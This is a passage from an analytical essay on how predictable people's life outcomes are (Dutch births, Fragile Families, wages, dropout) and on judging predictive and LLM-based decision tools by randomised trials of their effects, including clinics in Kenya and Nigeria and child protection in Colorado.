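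Yan and Rahal are right that scores alone can't show the upper limit on how well an outcome can be predicted. Scores establish only a minimum, so an outcome with low scores may be more predictable than they suggest. But researchers sometimes know enough about how an outcome comes about to estimate the limit without relying on scores.

### Predicting births in the Netherlands

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models used a detailed survey, and others used government registers covering the whole population. The score, F1, combines the share of people who had a child that a model correctly identified with the share of its predicted parents who had a child.

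| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes for training | 987 | About 4 million |
| Actual parents found by the best model | 66% | 64% |
| Predicted parents who had a child | 91% | 55% |
| Best F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling for F1 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 easier to get. When the researchers adjusted for this, the survey model's F1 fell to 0.63, still no worse than the register model's. The survey had asked people whether they intended to have children, and that answer alone gave an F1 of 0.64 before the adjustment. The registers had nothing equivalent. Adding more people to the register data made little difference beyond about 100,000, so for births, a relevant question improved prediction more than millions of extra cases did.

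To estimate the ceiling, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which age, partnership and intentions determine who tries for a child. The simulation then randomly determines when conception happens, whether the pregnancy survives and whose contraception fails. Nobody knows what share of births result from failed contraception, so they tried values from 1% to 17%, which gives a range for the ceiling.

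For the survey, the ceiling is 0.06 to 0.14 below a perfect score, and the best model is 0.24 below. Chance in reproduction could therefore account for between a quarter and a little over half of the best model's shortfall. The models had room to improve whether the true ceiling is lower, because couples also split up and lose jobs unexpectedly, or higher, because medical data could predict some of what the simulation treats as chance.

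Two newer methods, a fine-tuned language model and a transformer trained on people's life histories, both reached an F1 of 0.57 on the register data, slightly below a conventional method based on decision trees. Language models could still help where data are scarce, because they bring in knowledge from outside the survey. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, turning survey records into sentences and training a 24-billion-parameter language model on them.

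### Outcomes that are easier to predict

Six outcomes cover little of a person's life, so Cantrell and colleagues predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 from the Fragile Families survey. The median score was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. But the score was 0.53 for household income, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.63 for whether the child's carer was married to the other parent.

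Many of the predictable outcomes change slowly or follow a regular course. For height, a model using only the child's sex scored 0.33. Adding the child's height for their age at 9 raised the score to 0.62, which matched the best of the thousands of more complex models. Across all outcomes, the chosen model outscored a one-variable model by a median of 0.01. Outcomes about parents were more predictable (median 0.11) than outcomes about children (median 0.02), possibly because adults' lives are more settled than teenagers'.

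The survey could probably support better predictions than these results show. Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half of the families, keeping the other half for a final check. They also applied the same automatic procedure to every outcome.

Hourly wages are also fairly predictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 2025 study by Zheng and Cheng in which the score for people in their 40s was 0.53. Total income and employment status were hard to predict in the same study, but household income was among the easiest outcomes to predict in the Fragile Families data. How well income can be predicted evidently depends on whose income it is, how researchers measure it and what they already know.

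Freiesleben and Zezulka also count student dropout as a more predictable case, and the Wisconsin warning system had an AUC of 0.80. An AUC is not directly comparable with the Challenge's $R^2$ scores. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pupils drop out. A model gives 200 pupils a 37.5% risk, and 75 of them drop out. It gives the other 800 a risk of about 3%, and 25 of them drop out. Its AUC is 0.81, but its $R^2$ is 0.21, about the same as the best score for grades. Part of the apparent difference between dropout and grades may therefore come from the choice of score.

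A different kind of information can also help. *Large language models predict cognition and education* applied language models to essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The essays predicted cognition and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. Those people went to school in a very different time, so the result may not hold for today's pupils. But it shows that even thousands of survey answers can leave out useful information about a child.

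### Is there a true distribution to find?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that people with a given set of inputs have some true chance of each outcome, even if nobody knows it. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, deny that such chances exist in the social world. They accept that a true distribution is a useful idealisation for roulette wheels, which are very stable, but they think probabilities about people depend on choices made by whoever builds the model.

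One such choice is whom to count. Höltgen and Williamson trained pairs of models to predict income from US census data, one on data from 2017 alone and the other on data from 2014 to 2017. The two were about equally accurate in 2018, but for around 10% of people their predictions differed by 10% or more. In another example, only three people in a population share a very favourable financial profile, and two happen to default on a loan. If the true distribution is just the pattern in that population, the true risk of default for this profile is two-thirds and a bank should refuse such people, but nobody would want a model to learn that.

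They replace expected error with the error rate in a definite, finite population. If a researcher has seen $l$ people and $k$ remain, the quantity of interest is

$$u'(f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ell\big(f(x_j),\,y_j\big)$$

where the sum runs over the $k$ real people whom the researcher has not seen.

Classical learning theory survives almost unchanged. Its central results limit the probability that a model does much worse on new data than on its training data. Höltgen and Williamson instead count the possible ways of drawing $l$ people from all $l+k$. For yes/no outcomes, and with at least as many unseen people as seen ones, they prove that the share of draws in which any available model's two error rates differ by more than $\epsilon$ is less than

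$$9\,\frac{(2l)^h}{h!}\,e^{-\epsilon^2 l/4}$$

where $h$ measures how flexible the class of models is, and $l$ must exceed $2/\epsilon$. For a large enough sample this share is tiny, just as in the classical theory.

The change makes little difference to an ordinary test score. Suppose a town has 10,000 people, and a model makes wrong predictions for 20% of a random sample of 1,000. The usual margin is about 2.5 percentage points for its expected error and about 2.6 for its error on the other 9,000 people.

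The change matters much more for irreducible error. With 12,942 variables, probably no two families in the Challenge gave identical answers. In a finite population where every family is unique, a table listing each family's outcome would make no errors, so the irreducible error is zero, even though nobody could write that table in advance. To get a positive irreducible error, one has to imagine further families with the same answers but different outcomes, and Höltgen and Williamson think there is no fact about how those imaginary families would fare.

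A defender of true distributions can reasonably reply that, in the loan example, two defaults among three people give a very noisy estimate of the true probability, not the probability itself. The defender can also treat the two census models as imperfect estimates of the same true probabilities, which would explain why they were about equally accurate.

The defender can also point out that nobody draws next year's people at random. The theorem shows that most draws are representative, but to expect a model to work next year, we must assume that this year's people and next year's are alike in the relevant ways. A common version is exchangeability, which treats every division into seen and unseen people as equally probable. Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge that this is an additional assumption. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless series of people as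 exchangeable will make the same forecasts as someone who thinks they are independent draws from an unknown distribution. So we can still use distributions to organise our expectations, though this doesn't prove that they exist in the world.

Höltgen and Williamson's practical advice is sound even if the defender is right. A benchmark's makers should name the population they want to draw conclusions about and explain why they think it resembles the people they tested.

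### What the evidence supports

Neither side of this dispute can conclude from the Challenge's low scores that lives are inherently unpredictable. Those who believe in true distributions can't use the scores to separate irreducible error from learning error, and Höltgen and Williamson don't think there is an irreducible error to discover.

The evidence does support the narrower claim that, with the survey and register data used so far, forecasts of most individual outcomes several years ahead range from poor to moderately accurate, and complex models often predict little better than simple ones. The evidence is strongest for teenagers from poorer families in US cities. Traits that change slowly are the main exception, and a single well-chosen question can improve accuracy considerably.

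This is a reason to distrust ambitious claims for risk scores in child protection or criminal justice, but it doesn't show how well any particular tool works. Such tools often predict only weeks or months ahead, which should make prediction easier. But an agency has to apply patterns from earlier years to new people, while the Challenge's teams could learn from other children's outcomes at 15 in the same year. An agency considering a complex tool should therefore compare it with a model that uses three or four variables, testing both on the agency's own later cases.

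## Measuring what a system changes instead of whether it matches labels

An employment office may find that a complex model predicts long-term unemployment better than a simple one, but still not know whether using it would get anyone into work. Freiesleben and Zezulka set conditions for acting on a high score that concern costs and benefits, fairness across groups and effects on the wider system. The score by itself meets none of them. Liu and colleagues therefore want to evaluate such systems as interventions, by how they change decisions and people's lives.

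### Highest risk or greatest benefit

Suppose an employment office has one training place and two candidates. Without training, the first has a 90% risk of being out of work in a year, and the second has a 50% risk. Training would lower the first person's risk to 85% and the second's to 20%. Ranking by risk gives the place to the first person, although training would reduce the second person's risk by six times as much.

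The treatment effect is the difference between a person's outcome with help, $Y(1)$, and without it, $Y(0)$:

$$\tau=Y(1)-Y(0)$$

If $Y$ is 1 for someone who is out of work and 0 otherwise, the average effect of help is −0.05 for people like the first candidate and −0.30 for people like the second. Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without help, so researchers estimate average effects by comparing similar people who did and did not receive it.

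With 100 candidates of each kind and 100 places, the office could expect these results.

| How the office fills the places | People out of work after a year | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 140 | 0 |
| Highest risk first | 135 | 5 |
| Lottery | 122.5 | 17.5 |
| Greatest benefit first | 110 | 30 |

The ranking by risk is perfectly accurate but does worse than a lottery. A benchmark would not show this, because on records of people who had no training, the ranking by risk would have an AUC of 0.74 and the ranking by benefit an AUC of 0.26, far worse than guessing.

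Ranking people by risk works well when it puts them in the same order as ranking them by benefit, as it would if job training cut everyone's risk of staying unemployed by a third. *Empirically Understanding the Value of Prediction in Allocation* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which job training helped high-risk people more. Trainees spend less time looking for work, which does little harm to people who would have stayed unemployed anyway but delays those who would soon have found a job.

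The office might also care more about one candidate's unemployment than the other's. In *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) propose giving each person's benefit an explicit weight. They point out that an unweighted average such as accuracy also implies a choice of weights. In the example, the office should give the first candidate the place only if it considers a year out of work more than six times as bad for that candidate as for the second.

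Effects on the wider system can undo a benefit that researchers have measured correctly. If the town has a fixed number of vacancies, the 30 people who find work because of the training may take jobs that 30 others would have got. Trained jobseekers would do better than untrained ones, but unemployment in the town would stay the same.

### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition excludes software that applies hand-written eligibility rules and software that sends police patrols to places. The team gathered 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, then studied eight with especially serious consequences,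 including COMPAS, the Allegheny child-protection tool and HireVue's software for screening job applicants. They identify seven shortcomings that undermine developers' common claims that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient.

| Shortcoming | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A pupil who is likely to leave because of a move to another city gains little from help aimed at preventing dropout |
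| The target differs from what matters | Sales figures leave out how an employee treats colleagues |
| The training data differ from the place of use | In some areas that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, and an outside study found 0.63 |
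| Performance differs between groups | COMPAS has different false positive rates for Black and White defendants |
| People cannot contest decisions effectively | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
| People change their behaviour to suit the system | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to look after their own |

Promising a better model is a weak answer to this argument, because every such system needs a target and past data, so we should expect new ones to have the same problems. Fixing these problems also removes much of what made the systems attractive. An agency can run experiments to find out whom its help benefits, but these may take years, and it can no longer simply buy a finished tool. If it lets people challenge their scores, it has to pay staff to explain the model and hear appeals. Wang and colleagues conclude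 that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify them. Their paper includes 27 questions for developers to answer.

Wang and colleagues looked for all seven shortcomings in each of the eight systems, but found only partial or circumstantial evidence for 34 of the 56 combinations. They blame this mainly on developers' secrecy and a lack of research. That explanation is plausible, but the extent of some of the problems is still unknown.

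Defenders of these systems can reply that existing decisions share many of the same shortcomings. Judges can't observe undetected crimes either, and they never learn how the defendants they jailed would have behaved if released. Written rules may be no better. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a model, which is often to sort people into priority categories. In one study they cite, the categories for housing vouchers loosely combined health needs, local ties and ideas about who deserves help, and weren't formally linked to particular housing outcomes.

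Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would have the same flaws or cause other serious harm. But they think there are often alternatives, such as a lottery among qualified applicants or a simple public rule. For example, when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, US authorities gave priority to groups such as health workers and older people. Everyone could understand the order and argue about it. An accuracy score would not measure this advantage over a complex model.

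The defender's reply shows that a list of flaws can't settle whether to use a system. A tool might fall short of everything its developer claims and still do better than an overworked caseworker with ten minutes per file. But the reply gives no evidence that it does, so the burden of proof stays with the developer, and meeting it requires comparing outcomes with and without the tool.

### Better predictions or more places

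Money spent on a useful model could instead fund other improvements. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues offer a method and software for comparing investments in better prediction, helping more people, and providing better help. They first apply it to German employment records. If an office can help 100 of every 1,000 jobseekers and wants to reach the 150 who will be unemployed longest, choosing at random reaches 15 of them. A model trained on the records reaches 42, and perfect prediction would reach 100. The model therefore achieves about a third of the possible gain over random choice.

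The researchers then looked at jobseekers over 35 with no information about their last job, who are about 3% of the total. Caseworkers could spend an hour interviewing each of them to improve the predictions, or use the same hours to help more people, with each extra place taking four hours. The interviews would be the better use of time only if they reduced the typical prediction error for this group by at least 20%. That is ambitious, since a 17% reduction would make the group as predictable as everyone else. If caseworkers interviewed only those near the cut-off, where new information is most likely to change the decision, the required reduction would be less than 5%.

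These figures are based on the assumption that a place given to the wrong person is wasted but does no harm. If training instead sets the wrong person back as much as it helps the right one, then 42 of the 100 people the model selects benefit and 58 lose, so the programme does more harm than good. Filling more places in the same way would add to the harm, and better predictions would reduce it. Extra places also lost their value in the researchers' simulations as the harm from misplaced training grew, while better predictions became more valuable.

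The second case is cash transfers to poor households in Ethiopia. A programme has to survey households to find out who is poor, typically at $13 each, so surveying 100 households costs as much as 13 transfers of $100. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used data from 4,694 households to simulate how to divide a budget between surveys and transfers. For yearly budgets below about $1.5 billion, the best plan was to survey only some households and spend the rest on transfers. Above that, it was worth surveying every household.

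How much to spend on surveys also depended on a value judgement. One version of the simulation treated a transfer to any household with below-average consumption as equally valuable. The other gave a transfer of $b$ dollars to a household with yearly consumption $w$ the value

$$u=\frac{(w+b)^{1-\rho}-w^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}$$

with $\rho=3$. By this formula, $100 is worth about seven times as much to a household living on $500 a year as to one living on $1,000. Finding the very poorest then matters more, and the best plan spends more on surveys.

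Both cases are simulations. The German one gives full credit for finding a person at risk, even if the help would not work for them. An office can use it to see which investment looks promising, but measuring the effect of the help requires a different kind of study.

### Better notes in Kenyan clinics

A randomised trial can measure such an effect directly. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one at 16 Kenyan clinics. The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult. An assistant based on a language model checked the notes of 52 officers as they typed, and another 51 worked without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

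*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an earlier study of an almost identical tool in the same clinics. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Expert reviewers in the trial also preferred the assisted notes, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the assistant.

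Patients in the assisted group did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of them and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were lower with the assistant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction because some clinics had many more patients in one group than in the other. One clinic supplied 23% of the assisted patients and 9% of the rest. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more. The assistant may therefore help a little, but a large benefit is unlikely.

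One likely reason is that clinical officers often did not act on good advice. Experts reviewed the advice in 1,000 of the assistant's most serious alerts and judged 92% of it safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 72%. A benchmark of the advice would have recorded the 92%, but patients get the treatment the clinical officer chooses. Most patients also needed no better treatment, since about 98% had no treatment failure even without the assistant.

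The reviewers of the notes may also have been too generous. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan if they wished. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. A doctor then examined each patient and later compared the plans from before and after the feedback without knowing which was which.

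Academic doctors who had only the written notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. Someone who reads only the note can check whether it is complete and consistent, but not whether the health worker overlooked a symptom. A benchmark with labels from such readers could therefore give a tool a high score for improving the notes, even if care did not improve.

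### A risk score in child protection

A tool can also do more good than you would expect from its accuracy. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a Colorado county where teams of social workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. In a trial covering 4,681 children, the teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for about half of the families, chosen at random. The score predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, with an AUC of 0.76.

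The tool closely resembles the Allegheny tool, one of Wang and colleagues' eight cases, and has several of the shortcomings they describe. Foster care is a proxy for maltreatment, past removals may reflect bias, and the score does not estimate which children an investigation would help. Even so, children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries.

The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health, not by following the score. They investigated about the same share of families with the score as without it, and did not increase investigations of high-scoring children. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score saved them effort on family history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that using the score alone to choose whom to investigate would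 have worked less well than the teams' choices with its help, a difference that a benchmark testing only the score would not have detected.

The trial also bears on fairness. Without the score, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after adjustment for risk. With it, they investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, and the researchers detected no increase in harm. But only about 4% of the children were Black, so they could have missed a moderate increase. The main result, a fall of 0.05 standard deviations in a combined index of harm, is not overwhelming either (p = 0.046).

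This trial is evidence that a system with these flaws need not do harm. It is weaker evidence about automated decisions, because the social workers had information the model lacked and always made the final decision. It also provides the kind of justification Wang and colleagues demand from developers.

### What trials cost and what they miss

Trials of rare outcomes have to be very large. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from $p_0$ to $p_1$, a simple trial needs about

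$$n=7.85\times\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

patients in each group. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, that is about 73,000 per group, and more if chance assigns clinicians instead of patients. Agweyu and colleagues report that they would have needed over 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths. They and their partners decided not to extend the trial. Many researchers measure something easier. Of the 11 studies in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, only five reported outcomes for patients.

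Results also arrive late. The Kenyan assistant ran on GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026), and OpenAI had released several newer models by the time the results came out in June 2026. A newer model may give better advice, but that won't help much if clinical officers still ignore it. The findings about how staff respond will probably stay useful longer than those about the model.

Law and ethics limit what researchers can compare. In Nigeria, the health workers in the study did not treat anyone, so Abaluck and colleagues could not measure whether the feedback helped patients recover. In Colorado, the law did not allow a group in which the score alone decided, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how such a group would have done. Their estimate faces some of the same problems with missing outcomes that affect bail data.

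A tool that works in one place may fail in another, because its effect depends on the staff and on the help available. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used student data to decide whom to contact and when, and graduation rose by 7 percentage points. They also cite a trial in which employment caseworkers largely ignored recommendations based on estimated benefit, which a risk score does not provide. The Colorado teams had about five members and discussed every case, so a county where one person decides alone might benefit less from the same score.

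Before-and-after comparisons are easier to run but harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced risk scores for defendants. They caution that such tools often arrive with other reforms, so the comparison can't isolate the scores' effect.

Randomisation doesn't correct a bad outcome measure either. Hospital records omit injured children whom nobody takes to hospital. Suppose 10% of children are injured in both groups of a trial, but parents take 80% of the injured children to hospital in one group and only 64% in the other, where they fear another investigation. Recorded injuries would be 20% lower in the second group even though the true injury rate was the same. Grimon and Mills have no evidence that this happened, and hospital records are still a better measure than foster-care placements, which the teams' own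 decisions affect directly. In Kenya, experts decided which events counted as treatment failures, so that outcome also depended on their judgement.

### What a benchmark can do before deployment

Tests on past cases are quick and put no patients at risk, so they are a sensible way to choose tools for a trial. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of 1,469 records from the Kenyan clinics in 2024. The tool's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 7.8% of cases contained a recommendation that reviewers considered actively harmful. Of those 115 recommendations, 67 ended up in the clinicians' final notes. The tool also sometimes expanded abbreviations wrongly or got drug names wrong. Developers can look for such faults before a trial. These tests don't show that a tool helps patients, but very poor results are a good reason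 not to try it on them.

A benchmark can also help an institution set an upper bound on what to pay for better predictions. In the German example, perfect prediction would reach 58 more at-risk people per 1,000 jobseekers than the current model does. If the office values each place given to an at-risk person at $1,000, and giving a place to someone else does no harm, a better model is worth at most $58,000 per 1,000 jobseekers. The office can reject any model that would cost more than that without a trial.

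After a trial, the stored cases are a useful benchmark for the next version of the model. Developers can compare the new model's advice on them with the old model's, especially where the old advice changed what a clinician did. If the two models mostly agree on those cases, the trial's result is still reasonable evidence for the new one. If they often disagree, the clinics need another trial to find out whether the new model is better or worse.
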